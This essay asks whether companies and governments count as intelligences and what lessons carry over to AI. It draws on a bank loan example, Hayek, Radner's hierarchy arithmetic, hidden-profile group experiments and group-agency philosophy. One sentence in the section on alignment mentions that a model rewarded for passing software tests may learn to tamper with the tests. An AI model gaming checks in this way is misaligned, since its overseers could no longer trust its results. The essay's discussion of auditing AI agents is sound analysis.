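# Companies and Governments as Intelligences, and What AI Automation Does to Them

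## What does it mean to call a company or a government an intelligence?

An organisation is a lasting group with roles, rules and shared resources that acts as a unit, such as a company, a ministry or an army. Organisations take in information, decide and act on a scale that no single person can match. For that reason, several writers have called them intelligences, and some have called them artificial intelligences that existed long before computers. A bank deciding on a loan is an example of what these writers mean.

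Suppose a baker asks a bank for £100,000 over five years to buy ovens. A branch officer collects her accounts, and a credit bureau, a separate company, supplies her repayment record. An analyst works out that the bakery has £32,000 a year to spare for repayments. The bank's treasury desk, which raises the money the branches lend, has set the rate at 8 per cent. Repayments therefore come to about £24,300 a year, and the bakery's spare cash covers them 1.32 times. Two years ago, after losses on restaurants, a risk committee ruled that small food businesses must have spare cash of at least 1.25 times their repayments. The bakery meets this requirement, so a manager signs the loan.

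If the treasury desk raises the rate to 11 per cent, the repayments rise to about £26,100, the cover falls to 1.23, and the bank refuses the loan. Nobody in the bank has changed their opinion of the baker. The treasury staff have never heard of her, the committee was thinking of restaurants, the analyst divided one number by another, and the manager can truthfully say that the file did not meet the policy. The refusal has reasons and responds fairly sensibly to facts about the bakery, but no employee made the whole decision.

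Calling a company or a government an intelligence could mean that it processes information, that it acts on goals of its own, or that it resembles AI closely enough for lessons about one to apply to the other. People often treat these as a single claim, but each needs different evidence, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others.

The easiest of these claims to grant is that organisations process information, and the baker's loan is nearly enough to establish it. The economist Brad DeLong (2025) makes a broad version of the claim in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*. He describes markets, bureaucracies and democracies as "slow-AI" systems, meaning sets of rules, norms and institutions that process information and coordinate millions of people, though he adds that they are not AI in the sense of neural networks running on silicon. A market has no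 policy, board or goals, so if DeLong is right about markets, a system can process information on a huge scale without trying to achieve anything.

The claim about goals therefore needs its own argument. *The UFAI among us*, a forum post whose title abbreviates "unfriendly AI" (an AI whose goals run against people's), gives the example of Joe, an Apple employee who wants more money for himself. If Apple had absorbed its employees' wishes, it would give its money to Joe and his colleagues. Instead it acts to make money for Apple. The company seems to have copied Joe's wish but replaced Joe with itself, which Joe probably wouldn't have done on purpose. Readers of the post replied that "money for Apple" really means money for Apple's shareholders, who bought their shares for that purpose. One added that founders build companies to make money because the founders want money, and that if they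 had wanted cheese, the company would pursue cheese. These replies seem right, at least about this example, which shows that a company's aims can differ from its employees' aims but not that they differ from everyone's.

Other versions of the claim about goals are asserted without argument. *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, an essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, describes corporations as "nonhuman autonomous entities" that fulfil their missions without care for human beings. It does not argue that these missions belong to the companies rather than to the people who wrote them down, which is the point in dispute.

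### Two ways to define intelligence

How well a bank qualifies as an intelligence depends a good deal on the definition. Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, groups all three systems in one family. He notes that intelligence has no precise definition and that people apply the word to things with a cluster of attributes, among them an opaque ability to receive information, process it, and produce decisions or information of higher value. A shorter working definition of intelligence is the ability to turn information into more valuable decisions.

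The bank meets this definition. It turns a set of accounts, a repayment record and an interest rate, which are worth little separately, into a sound decision about £100,000, which is worth something. But a spreadsheet also meets the definition, unless the word "opaque" rules it out. Danzig thinks it does, because people tend to call a system "just computation" when they can readily follow and predict it. That is an accurate description of how people talk, but it makes intelligence depend partly on the observer. The bank's refusal may look like the decision of an inscrutable mind to the baker and like simple division to the analyst. Danzig accepts that intelligence depends partly on the observer, and compares it to beauty.

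Even under such a broad definition, not every group counts as an intelligence. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *Cybernetics* (1948), as quoted on the quotation page *Norbert Wiener*, that a group may have more information than its members or less. That depends on whether others notice what one member does and act on it in a way that reaches more of the group. Suppose the branch officer has heard that the bakery's landlord is about to sell the building, but the application form has no box for that. Then the bank doesn't know about the sale in any sense that affects the loan, even though the officer does.

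A more demanding definition treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many settings. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave it a mathematical form in 2007. They score an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ that the agent might face. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones, and each extra bit of description halves the weight. Nobody can calculate K exactly, and the formula is an ideal rather than a test that anyone could run. It is still useful here, because it makes plain what a company would have to supply.

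Measuring a company's intelligence would require a single score for how well the company does. Profit is the obvious candidate for a bank, but a bank also answers to regulators, and its managers may care more about this year's bonus than about profits in ten years. The company would also need to do well at many kinds of work. A bank that lends well to bakers might do badly at running a hospital. It could hire doctors, and real companies do enter new trades this way, but much of the new ability would come from the doctors, so it would be hard to say how much of the score belongs to the organisation.

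A state has a far wider range than a bank, since the same government may run courts, armies and clinics. But its goals are harder to define, because a health ministry and a finance ministry often want opposite things, and there is no agreed measure of how well the state as a whole is doing. Organisations therefore easily meet the definition about valuable decisions, but they only partly meet the definition about goals, and only after somebody has decided what their goals are.

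### The AI side of the comparison

To assess the remaining claim, that organisations resemble AI closely enough to teach us something about it, we need some idea of what current AI is. Most current systems are built on language models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* describes these as remarkably good "generative statistical models of human language", where language includes computer code. Developers take a very large body of text and adjust billions of numbers inside a program until it predicts well which fragment of text comes next. They then train it further, rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. To reply to a question, the model produces one fragment, adds it to the text so far, and repeats.

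An AI agent is an AI model that is given tools and a goal and takes a series of actions with little human direction. The model reads the goal and writes an action, such as a search of the bank's records. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then chooses another action, repeating this loop. An agent working on the baker's loan could fetch her accounts, calculate the cover, compare it with the policy and draft the letter of refusal. These tasks include most of what the branch officer, the analyst and the manager did, but not what the risk committee did.

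Alignment is how closely what a system pursues matches what the people it should serve want. This definition applies to banks as well as machines. A bank that pays its officers for each loan they sign will get many loans, some of them to people who cannot repay. Similarly, if a developer rewards a model for passing software tests, the model may learn to tamper with the tests. Experiments often measure something narrower than alignment, such as how often a model obeys a stated rule. A good score on such a measure does not show that the system is aligned.

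Superintelligence means an intellect far above the human level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), divides it by where the advantage comes from:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. It would be a loan officer who reads ten thousand files before lunch and judges each of them about as well as a good human officer would.
- A collective superintelligence joins a large number of smaller intellects, so that the whole performs far better than any existing system across many general fields.
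- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better, in something like the way that a person thinks better than a chimpanzee.

The science-fiction writers Charles Stross and Ted Chiang have come close to calling companies or states superintelligent. People who do so nearly always mean the collective kind, since a board meeting is not fast and consists of ordinary people. By Bostrom's wording, a collective superintelligence must far outperform existing systems. Those already included the companies and governments of 2014, so none of them could qualify just by being large. If the standard were one unaided human being, the answer would look quite different.

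Companies and governments most resemble AI in how they handle information. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* groups large models with markets and state bureaucracies, as systems that reorganise information other people have produced and so allow coordination on a large scale. The article borrows the phrase "artificial systems of human society" from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. This comparison doesn't require either AI models or institutions to have minds. *AI as Social Technology* takes a similar line, and its authors say they are unimpressed by stories of markets that suddenly become self-aware. Both papers accept that institutions process information and resemble AI, without claiming that institutions have goals.

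A lesson carries over between organisations and machines only if they are alike in the respect that the lesson relies on. Danzig suggests controlling learning machines somewhat as people control junior officials, with probation, supervision and repeated audits, because no test beforehand can cover every situation that either will meet. His suggestion requires only that both work from standardised inputs and will face cases that nobody foresaw.

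*The UFAI among us* draws a much bolder lesson. Its author observes that corporations come to value loyalty, status, independence and power much as people do, and suggests that such values are a predictable response to competition, which other AIs would therefore develop too. One reader objected that corporations consist of human beings, so human values are what one would expect to find in them anyway. This objection does serious damage. The inference to AI works only if the values come from competition and not from the staff, and companies are a poor place to tell these apart because every company so far has had both. (Language models complicate matters further, since they learn from human writing.)

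Readers of the same post also pointed out that companies cannot rapidly redesign themselves to become more intelligent, as some people fear an AI might. The author answered that companies do change how they work, and that a company using today's methods with 1950s technology would soon outmanoeuvre its 1950s rivals. That may be true, but an improvement that takes decades gives everyone else time to respond, and the worry about AI is largely that there would not be enough time.

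### Hobbes's artificial man and Wiener's machines of flesh and blood

The comparison is much older than the computer. Thomas Hobbes opens *Leviathan* (1651), his defence of sovereign power, by asking why, if life is only a motion of limbs, we may not say that watches and other self-moving engines have an artificial life. He then calls the state "but an artificial man", larger and stronger than a natural one. Sovereignty is its soul, magistrates are its joints, and reward and punishment are its nerves, since they move each member to do its duty. Counsellors are its memory, and equity and laws are "an artificial reason and will".

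Hobbes appears to make the claim about information when he gives the state memory and reason, and the claim about goals when he gives it a will. But he also says that people made this artificial man for their own protection and defence, and that its business is the people's safety, so its will serves a purpose its makers gave it. That will may in practice be a king's, since Hobbes allows the sovereign to be one man or an assembly. His account describes how the parts of a state ought to fit together, and it is not evidence that states have minds of their own.

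In December 1948 a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, reviewed Wiener's *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* and imagined a machine for governing, which would collect data on production, markets and opinion and work out the state's best move. Dubarle warned of a "prodigious Leviathan" beside which Hobbes's was a pleasant joke. Wiener (1950) quotes the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* but disagrees about where the danger lies. He thought such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He was more afraid that some people would use machines to control the rest, or that political leaders would govern by techniques so narrow that a machine might have conceived them. In the 1954 revision he adds that a sort of governing machine was already operating on both sides of the Cold War, consisting of a mechanical technique in the hands of "a machine-like group of men".

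A few pages later, Wiener warns about machines that make decisions. A machine that cannot learn will do literally what its owner asks. Wiener compares it to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants a father's wish for money through compensation for his son's death at the factory. A machine that can learn is more like a genie let out of a bottle, because it is not obliged to decide as its owner would have. Wiener ends by extending the warning to "machines of flesh and blood", meaning "bureaus and vast laboratories and armies and corporations". They too will give wrong answers to people who ask the wrong questions. Today this would be called a claim about alignment, and it doesn't require corporations to have minds or goals. For example, a bank that rewards its officers for signatures can get the signatures without getting what it wanted them for.

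Wiener was describing only organisations that use people as "cogs and levers and rods" and not as responsible human beings, a condition that later writers tend to drop. He presented the first edition of the book, in 1950, as a protest against that use of people. Under this condition, some organisations would be more machine-like than others, and an organisation could become more or less so. For example, a branch officer is not a cog in Wiener's sense if they can write on the baker's form that the landlord is selling and can count on somebody to read it.

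## How do organisations take in and use information?

One person could read the baker's whole loan file in an afternoon. A bank with 200,000 borrowers cannot rely on one person to read every file, because people read slowly, forget things and can compare only a few options at once. The economist Herbert Simon called this limit bounded rationality. He argued in the 1950s that people have too little information, time and brainpower to gather every relevant fact, examine every option and pick the best, as economists of his day usually assumed they did. Instead, people use rules of thumb and stop searching when they find an option that is good enough. Someone selling a house, for example, may decide on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it, without estimating what every possible buyer would pay.

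Models of bounded rationality now appear in every field of economics, but *Decentralized Information Processing in the Theory of Organizations* points out that only the study of organisations has always treated the idea as important. Bounded rationality explains much of an organisation's structure. If one banker could read and weigh everything, the bank would still need people to count the cash, but not most of its committees, forms and middle managers. Simon observed that an organisation helps its members by settling part of each decision in advance. The manager who signs the baker's loan doesn't have to work out how much spare cash a small food business should have, because the risk committee has already chosen a figure.

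The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the knowledge an economy depends on never exists in one place, a problem that faster reading would not solve. Each person holds an incomplete fragment, and the fragments often contradict each other. Hayek granted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with facts about particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. A shipper who makes a living by filling such ships does useful work that no textbook could have taught him. The economy benefits from what he knows only if he makes the decisions that depend on it or actively helps whoever does.

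Hayek argued against central planning of a whole economy. The planners would have to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location, quality and other ways, even though these differences may matter a great deal to a particular decision. Hayek concluded that planners must leave many decisions to the "man on the spot". But the man on the spot knows little about the rest of the economy, so he must somehow get the information he needs about it, and preferably no more.

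A company is a small planned economy, so Hayek's argument also applies inside it, up to a point. The bank's head office is in roughly the same position as Hayek's planners, and the branch officer who has heard that the bakery's landlord is selling up is the person on the spot. But head office has an advantage over the planners because it can call the officer and compare its plans with outside prices and rival banks.

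### What prices, forms and reporting lines leave out

Hayek's answer for the economy as a whole was the price system, which he explained with the example of tin. Suppose someone finds a new use for tin, or a mine closes. The price rises, and tens of thousands of people who use tin or things made of tin start to economise. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, and so the effect spreads. Almost none of these people know what happened. Hayek thought it very significant that they didn't need to know whether demand had risen or supply had fallen. He compared producers to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials.

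A price therefore compresses many facts into one number and leaves out what caused it to change. Most users don't need to know the cause, but some do. If a strike has closed the mine for a month, a canning company should probably pay the higher price and wait. If the ore has run out, the company should think about redesigning its cans. Today's price could be the same in both cases, although the price of tin for delivery next year would partly reflect the difference. Prices also reflect what people want only to the extent that they can pay for it. DeLong, who admires markets as computing devices, warns that their results can be efficient in a narrow technical sense and still socially catastrophic.

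Forms compress information because somebody decides beforehand which facts to record. Danzig draws here on James Scott's book *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which describes how governments standardised surnames, weights and measures, and registers of people and land. Officials at the centre could then record and compare things that only local people had understood, but they lost local detail. For example, a land register with one column for the owner cannot record a custom that lets one family plough a field and another graze it after the harvest.

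Forms leave out some information for good reason. Danzig notes that officials are supposed to decide on the record and ignore off-the-record conversations, whereas a market price can absorb rumours, guesses and the weather. A government office should not change its rulings with the weather. An "anything else?" box on the bank's form would capture the landlord's plans, which the bank now misses, but it would also let in the officer's opinion of the baker's accent.

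In a reporting line, each manager summarises what the people below have said and passes it up. Summarising loses detail, much as statistics do, and can distort the information, since the people who write the summaries often care about the result. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization* (2008) models a company whose division managers know their local conditions, look after their own interests, and face no penalty for what they say. In this model, a greater need for coordination worsens communication with headquarters but improves it between divisions. Leaving decisions to the divisions can therefore work better than deciding centrally, even when coordination matters a great deal.

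Suppose the bank's northern region wants seven-year business loans and its southern region wants five-year ones, but headquarters wants one standard loan. The northern manager guesses that headquarters will split the difference, so she asks for nine years. The southern manager guesses the same and asks for three. The more the bank needs a single standard, the more headquarters will compromise, and the more each manager gains by exaggerating. Headquarters ends up with two numbers it can't trust, even though both managers knew what their own regions wanted.

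### A hierarchy as a parallel computer

Even honest managers take time to pass information along. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treats a firm's managers as information processors with limited capacity. He judges a network of them by how many processors it uses and how much time passes between information arriving and a decision being carried out. According to *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, Radner was the first to apply to organisations a model of computation that counts sequential steps, which makes it possible to account for the delay properly.

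The simplest case is adding up a column of figures. Suppose that a clerk needs one step to read a number and add it to a running total, and that N figures arrive at once. One clerk working alone needs N steps. If P clerks share the figures equally, each finishes a subtotal after N/P steps, and the clerks then have P subtotals to combine. In the next step, half the clerks hand their subtotals to the other half, who add them in. Half as many subtotals remain. The clerks repeat this until one of them has the grand total, which takes log₂ P steps, because that is how many times P can be halved before it reaches one. So

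delay = N/P + log₂ P

when P is a power of two that divides N, with a little rounding otherwise. For 1,024 figures, the results are as follows. The last column assumes that the firm pays every clerk until the total is ready.

| Clerks | Steps adding figures | Steps combining subtotals | Total delay | Clerk-steps paid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 32 | 32 | 5 | 37 | 1,184 |
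| 512 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 5,632 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 11,264 |

The first 31 extra clerks make the work almost 28 times faster and add only about 16 per cent to the wage bill. The next 480 save 26 more steps but multiply the wage bill by nearly five. Going from 512 clerks to 1,024 saves nothing, because the clerks spend one less step adding but one more combining their results. No number of clerks can get below 11 steps. If the column doubles in length, the minimum rises to 12, so a larger organisation that wants to use all its information has to wait slightly longer for it.

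The resulting hierarchy is less regular than the pyramid on an organisation chart. With 32 clerks, the one who finishes with the grand total first adds up 32 ordinary figures herself. She then receives five subtotals in turn, covering the work of one, two, four, eight and sixteen clerks. She therefore hears directly from a clerk at the very bottom as well as from one who has combined the work of half the office.

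The same arithmetic works for any task in which the clerks can group the items however they like, such as finding the lowest of 1,024 bids or counting the borrowers who have missed a payment. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* points out that in models where new tasks keep arriving, including one of Radner's, extra managers let the organisation handle a faster flow of tasks as well as finish each one sooner. One team can start on Tuesday's figures while another is still combining Monday's.

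This is a useful way to think about delay, and it gives one reason for leaving decisions to branches that doesn't depend on secret or local knowledge. A branch can act on its own few figures from this morning, while head office acts on a complete total that is already out of date. But the clerks in the example are unlike real managers. They never exaggerate, they know exactly what to pass on and to whom, and they lose nothing that matters when they turn 32 numbers into one. A bank that adds up its loans to food businesses will get the right total, but the total won't show that the restaurants are failing and the bakeries are fine. Luis Garicano's later model of hierarchy is closer to office life in one respect, since its workers send up only the problems they cannot solve.

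### Facts that a group has and doesn't use

People in meetings often keep quiet about what they know. Psychologists study this with group tasks called hidden profiles, in which members can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each of them holds alone.

*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives the example of three judges choosing between two job candidates. Candidate A has six strengths and three weaknesses, while candidate B has three strengths and six weaknesses, so A is clearly better. The experimenter tells every judge about all of A's weaknesses and B's strengths, but gives each judge a different two of A's strengths and a different two of B's weaknesses. Each judge therefore knows of two strengths and three weaknesses for A, and three strengths and two weaknesses for B. If they vote before sharing what they know, they will unanimously choose B, even though each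 has judged sensibly from the facts available.

Discussion may not fix this, because facts that several people know are more likely to come up. Suppose each judge has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, independently of the others. A fact that only one judge knows then has a 40 per cent chance of coming up. A fact that all three know comes up unless all three stay silent, so its chance is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent. In a group of six, a fact that everyone knows would have about a 95 per cent chance, while a fact known to one person would still have a 40 per cent chance. On this arithmetic, the extra time in a bigger meeting goes mostly to what everyone already knew. Experimental results fit this fairly well. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarises them as showing that enlarging a group from, say, three members to eight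 typically lengthens discussion and raises the proportion of shared information, but does not necessarily bring out more unshared facts or improve decisions.

The largest body of evidence comes from a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years of research. According to the heart-rate paper, the meta-analysis found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had all the information. Both kinds of group had the same facts, distributed differently, so the comparison is good evidence that scattering the facts causes the failures.

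*I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports two further results from the same meta-analysis. The quality of a group's decision had a correlation of 0.56 with how fully the group pooled its unshared facts, and of 0.25 with how much the discussion concentrated on them. Squaring these correlations shows that pooling accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation in decision quality, and concentration for about 6 per cent. It seems to matter more that the critical facts come up at all than that they dominate the conversation. These two results are weaker evidence about causes than the comparison between kinds of group, because a group that pools its facts well may also be better in other ways.

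Groups that pool all their facts can still fail, because their members also have to change their minds. Nicholson and colleagues describe a calculation by Faulmüller and others that almost half of all groups would still fail if their members exchanged everything, because people give more weight to facts that fit the preference they arrived with. They also describe experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, in which 61 per cent of people solved the problem when they were not told which candidate the others preferred. Only 28 per cent did when they were told, even if one of the others preferred the right candidate. The researchers then found that groups meeting face to face could do better just by changing the order of discussion. Of the groups that went through the candidates' attributes before stating any preferences, 40 per cent found the right answer, compared with 7 per cent of those that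 started with their preferences.

Other remedies have had mixed results. In the studies that Nicholson and colleagues review, giving each candidate an advocate brought out more unshared facts but did not improve the decisions. Making it clearer who knew what improved both the sharing of facts and the decisions. Nicholson and colleagues themselves asked groups to imagine that the person they had chosen had turned out badly, and to explain why. In a hiring task, this also improved both.

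It is hard to tell from these experiments how often real organisations fail in this way. The experimenters deliberately arranged the facts so that first impressions would mislead everyone, and in ordinary work first impressions are presumably often right. A real committee can also adjourn and ask around. On the other hand, volunteers in a laboratory have little reason to hide anything, while the branch officer may keep quiet about the landlord because she gets a bonus for each loan. What the experiments do establish is that a group can contain all the facts it needs, held by people who want the right answer, and still not use them. (Researchers have since set the same kind of task for teams of AI agents.)

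### Markets, bureaucracies and machines as one family

Danzig thinks that markets, bureaucracies and machine learning share the losses described so far. In his account, all three reduce the world to narrow, standardised inputs (prices, ticked boxes and pixels, respectively), which brings speed and scale but strips away context.

He argues that the three are also alike in finding patterns without understanding what causes them. A falling barometer regularly comes before rain, so someone can use it to predict rain without knowing why it works. Danzig's best example is the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who discovered that the planets move in ellipses but could not say why. Isaac Newton supplied the cause two-thirds of a century later. In Danzig's view, markets, the lower levels of a bureaucracy and deep learning (machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers) only find patterns,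 as Kepler did, and only people work out the causes, as Newton did.

These systems combine so many inputs that nobody can easily trace how they reached a result. Danzig thinks how much this opacity matters depends on a person's role. A driver can use an automatic gearbox without understanding it. An officer who has to combine a machine's warning with other considerations before firing a missile needs to understand more, and a regulator needs to understand more still. Danzig thinks someone in the baker's position will mind the bank's opacity less than being known to it only as a handful of figures.

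Bureaucracies, markets and machine-learning systems all depend on a steady supply of data, but they get it differently. Bureaucracies can require people to provide it, as governments do with tax returns. Markets give people a reason to reveal it, because someone who knows something about tin can profit by trading on that knowledge. Machine-learning systems have mostly had to rely on data that others produced or on simulated data. Bad data harms all three. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bonds built on risky mortgages carried the top credit rating, and investors who relied on that rating had no simple way to check the underlying mortgages.

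Danzig's proposal to supervise learning machines like junior officials would change how engineers work. They usually test a machine against a specification, approve it, and then check only for wear. Employers give officials more power mainly based on their performance in the job, and Danzig wants overseers to extend or withdraw a machine's powers in the same way. At the bank, an AI agent might begin by drafting decisions for an officer to sign. If auditors found its drafts sound after six months, it might approve loans of up to £10,000 by itself, and it would lose that power if its audit results got worse.

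This seems sensible, and better than a single test at the start. But an audit that is adequate for a person may be far too small for a machine. If auditors check 300 randomly chosen files and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, since at that rate about one such sample in twenty would contain no mistakes. An official who handles 500 files a year would then make five bad decisions, while a system that handles a million would make 10,000, which might all be the same mistake. Danzig does recognise a related problem, that the overseers of machines will have much less time to develop methods of supervision than armies and civil services, which took decades or centuries.

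In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans start from much the same resemblance. Danzig calls all three systems intelligences, but Farrell and his colleagues conclude that people should stop thinking of large models mainly as intelligent agents and should regard them as a technology for using what other people have learned. Since these two careful accounts agree on the facts but still disagree about the word, those facts are probably not enough to settle whether it applies.

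The view of AI as a technology fits a language model that summarises documents better than it fits an AI agent that approves loans. DeLong, who shares much of this outlook, acknowledges the difference, describing the new systems as fast, adaptive and potentially autonomous, and the older ones as slow.

### Does the family resemblance hold?

The resemblance is strongest for inputs. It explains why markets, ministries and machines all tend to handle standard cases well and odd ones badly, and why people with odd cases make similar complaints about all three. It also matters to anyone who wants to replace the bank's staff with software. An AI agent that reads only the application form won't know about the landlord either, however capable it is, and it might do worse than the branch officer, who could have made a phone call.

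The claim about patterns is weaker. Danzig made it in January 2022, when he wrote that insight into causes was still exclusively human. Today's language models readily propose causes, and an AI agent can test a suspected fault in a program by changing one line and running it again. People disagree about how far this amounts to understanding, but it is no longer obvious that AI is limited to finding patterns, like Kepler, rather than causes, like Newton. The claim also fits bureaucracies imperfectly, as Danzig accepts by limiting it to their lower levels. Higher up, the bank's risk committee presumably asked why the restaurants had failed.

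"Pattern matching" also covers different processes. The analyst who compares 1.32 with 1.25 is applying a rule that the committee wrote down after it found the pattern. A neural network acquires its patterns in training. A market has no rule or training, only people who buy and sell for their own reasons. These differences affect how each system can be repaired. The bank can quickly repeal its rule. The developers of a neural network can't find the faulty line and delete it, so they have to retrain the network or put a check around it. Nobody can correct a price directly without interfering with the trading that gives the price its meaning. Lessons about what to put into these systems should therefore transfer between them better than lessons about how to repair them.

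The word "intelligence" is the hardest to justify. The human immune system takes in small fragments of molecules, matches them against patterns, depends on fresh samples, and produces valuable decisions in ways that few people can follow. It has every trait on Danzig's list, so it would have to count as an intelligence, even if not an artificial one. DeLong's list of "slow-AI" systems is longer than Danzig's, since it includes ideologies and professions, with their bar exams and tenure reviews. If an ideology and a stock exchange both qualify, calling a company intelligent adds little to the undisputed fact that it handles information.

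Psychologists who study groups use a stricter standard. They give groups a range of tasks and credit them with a general ability only if groups that do well at some tasks also tend to do well at the others. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined results from 857 groups in eight samples to see how well this general score predicted performance on separate tasks. The correlation was 0.26, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in performance. This is a modest amount of general intelligence, and the groups were taking tests rather than running an organisation.

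## Do organisations have beliefs and goals of their own?

Most people would say that the bank turned the baker down at 11 per cent because it thought the loan too risky and wanted its money back. Philosophers disagree about whether this is literally true of the bank or only a convenient way to talk about its staff.

Peter French argued for the literal reading in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He began with what he called a corporation's internal decision structure, which *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes as a chart of who answers to whom and a set of rules for making decisions. Together, the chart and rules subordinate individuals' intentions and acts and combine them into a corporate decision. French imagined three Gulf Oil executives voting on whether to join a uranium cartel. Each may have private reasons for his vote.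 But if they follow the company's procedures and vote in line with its policies, French thought, it is also true that Gulf Oil joined the cartel for reasons of its own. Similarly, the manager may have signed the baker's first loan because she wanted to clear her desk, while the bank lent because the bakery met its policy.

Critics replied that companies often don't make decisions the way their charts and rules prescribe. This matters because French wanted to hold companies morally responsible, and their worst practices are rarely written into their rules. To cover those practices, he would have to count unwritten practice as part of the decision-making structure, which makes it harder to distinguish a company's acts from acts that are only common among its staff.

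Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a more general account in their book *Group Agency* (2011), and List restates its conditions for agency in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). An agent has beliefs, which are states that represent how things are, and goals, which are states that encode how it would like things to be. It can also act on its beliefs to pursue its goals. A group agent is a group organised so that it meets these conditions as a unit. The bank seems to qualify, because it has credit files, lending targets and the power to pay out £100,000. The conditions are undemanding, though. List and Pettit's book opens with a simple robot as its example of an agent.

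List takes talk of what a bank wants literally, unlike talk of a car that doesn't want to start, because social scientists cannot explain what some groups do without ascribing goals to them. Economists treat firms as pursuing profit, and scholars of international relations often model the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War as two players in a game of strategy. List argues that if we need a property to explain how something behaves, we have provisional grounds for believing the property is real, much as physicists have for believing in electromagnetic fields. The argument doesn't extend to groups such as the pedestrians who happen to be on a street, since ascribing a collective goal to them explains nothing. List thinks that even workers on strike together remain separate agents.

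### Three votes on one loan

List and Pettit's best-known argument concerns voting. Suppose the baker now wants £2 million for a factory. This exceeds the manager's limit, so a committee of three decides. The bank's policy is to lend if the bakery can repay from its earnings and the factory would sell for enough to cover the debt, and to refuse otherwise.

| | Are the earnings sufficient? | Would the factory cover the debt? | Should the bank lend? |
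|---|---|---|---|
| Branch director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk officer | No | Yes | No |
| Property specialist | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority views are inconsistent even though each member's views are consistent. If the committee adopts the majority view on each question, it holds that the bakery meets both conditions and that the bank should still refuse. It could not give the baker a reason, because it has rejected both possible reasons for refusing. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

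The problem does not depend on an unlucky choice of numbers. Each member can hold one of four combinations of views on the two conditions. If all four were equally likely and members decided independently, a committee of three would face this problem in 6 cases out of 64, or about 9 per cent of the time. In a very large committee the figure would approach 25 per cent. Each condition would pass about half the time, so both would pass about a quarter of the time, but the loan itself would almost never pass because only about a quarter of the members would favour it. Members of a real committee read the same file, so their views are not independent and the true rate could be quite different.

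The committee could vote only on the two conditions and let the policy settle the rest. The bank would then lend, although two of the three members think it shouldn't. Or the committee could vote only on the loan and refuse it, but it would have no official view on the earnings or the factory. It could also let the branch director decide everything, which would give consistent answers but ignore the other two members' votes. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual views, count all members equally, decide each question by the same rule using only the votes on that question, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. A committee that insists on complete and consistent answers must therefore sometimes overrule a majority of its members.

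A group can make a decision that every member disagrees with. Suppose the policy has a third condition, and each of the three members doubts a different condition. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the bank lends, even though all three members think it should refuse.

Realists, who hold that group agents literally exist, infer from such cases that a group's attitudes are its own. List and Pettit accept that a group's view could not change unless something about its members' contributions changed. But the members' views on a particular question do not settle the group's view on that question. When the committee votes only on the conditions, knowing what the members think about the loan itself would not reveal what the bank will do. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) quotes List and Pettit's conclusion that a rational group "has to develop a mind of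 its own".

The example is better evidence about beliefs than about goals, because all three members want the bank to make sound loans, as do its shareholders. The bank goes against its members' wishes only in its judgement about one factory. An organisation's goal can also differ from its members' goals if a policy outlives the people who agreed on it. If the risk committee retired and its successors all preferred a limit other than 1.25, the staff would still enforce the old one until the new members agreed on a replacement. Even so, a goal that no current member shares does not necessarily conflict with what people want.

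### The case for individuals

In two books on collective action (2016 and 2017), Kirk Ludwig argues that only people act. When two friends carry a sofa upstairs, two people bring about one event, and the sentence "they carried the sofa" does not require a third agent made up of both. Companies are harder for this view to explain, because most of a bank's clerks and shareholders do nothing when it signs a contract. Ludwig answers that people can give someone the role of acting for them, as a client does with a lawyer. A manager's signature commits the bank because the people concerned accept rules that give her signature that effect.

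On this analysis, "the bank lent to the baker" can be true without implying that the bank has a mind of its own. The sentence describes the manager's act and the rules that other people maintain.

Others treat group goals as a useful fiction. Manuel Velasquez, whom Fourie credits with the strongest sustained objection to French, says actions always begin in a company's members. The company shapes and carries out their intentions but has none itself. In his view, people have intrinsic intentionality, meaning that beliefs and purposes literally exist in their conscious minds, while a company has only "as-if" intentionality. Sometimes we ascribe a purpose to it by analogy, and sometimes a legislature or court requires everyone to treat it as if it had one.

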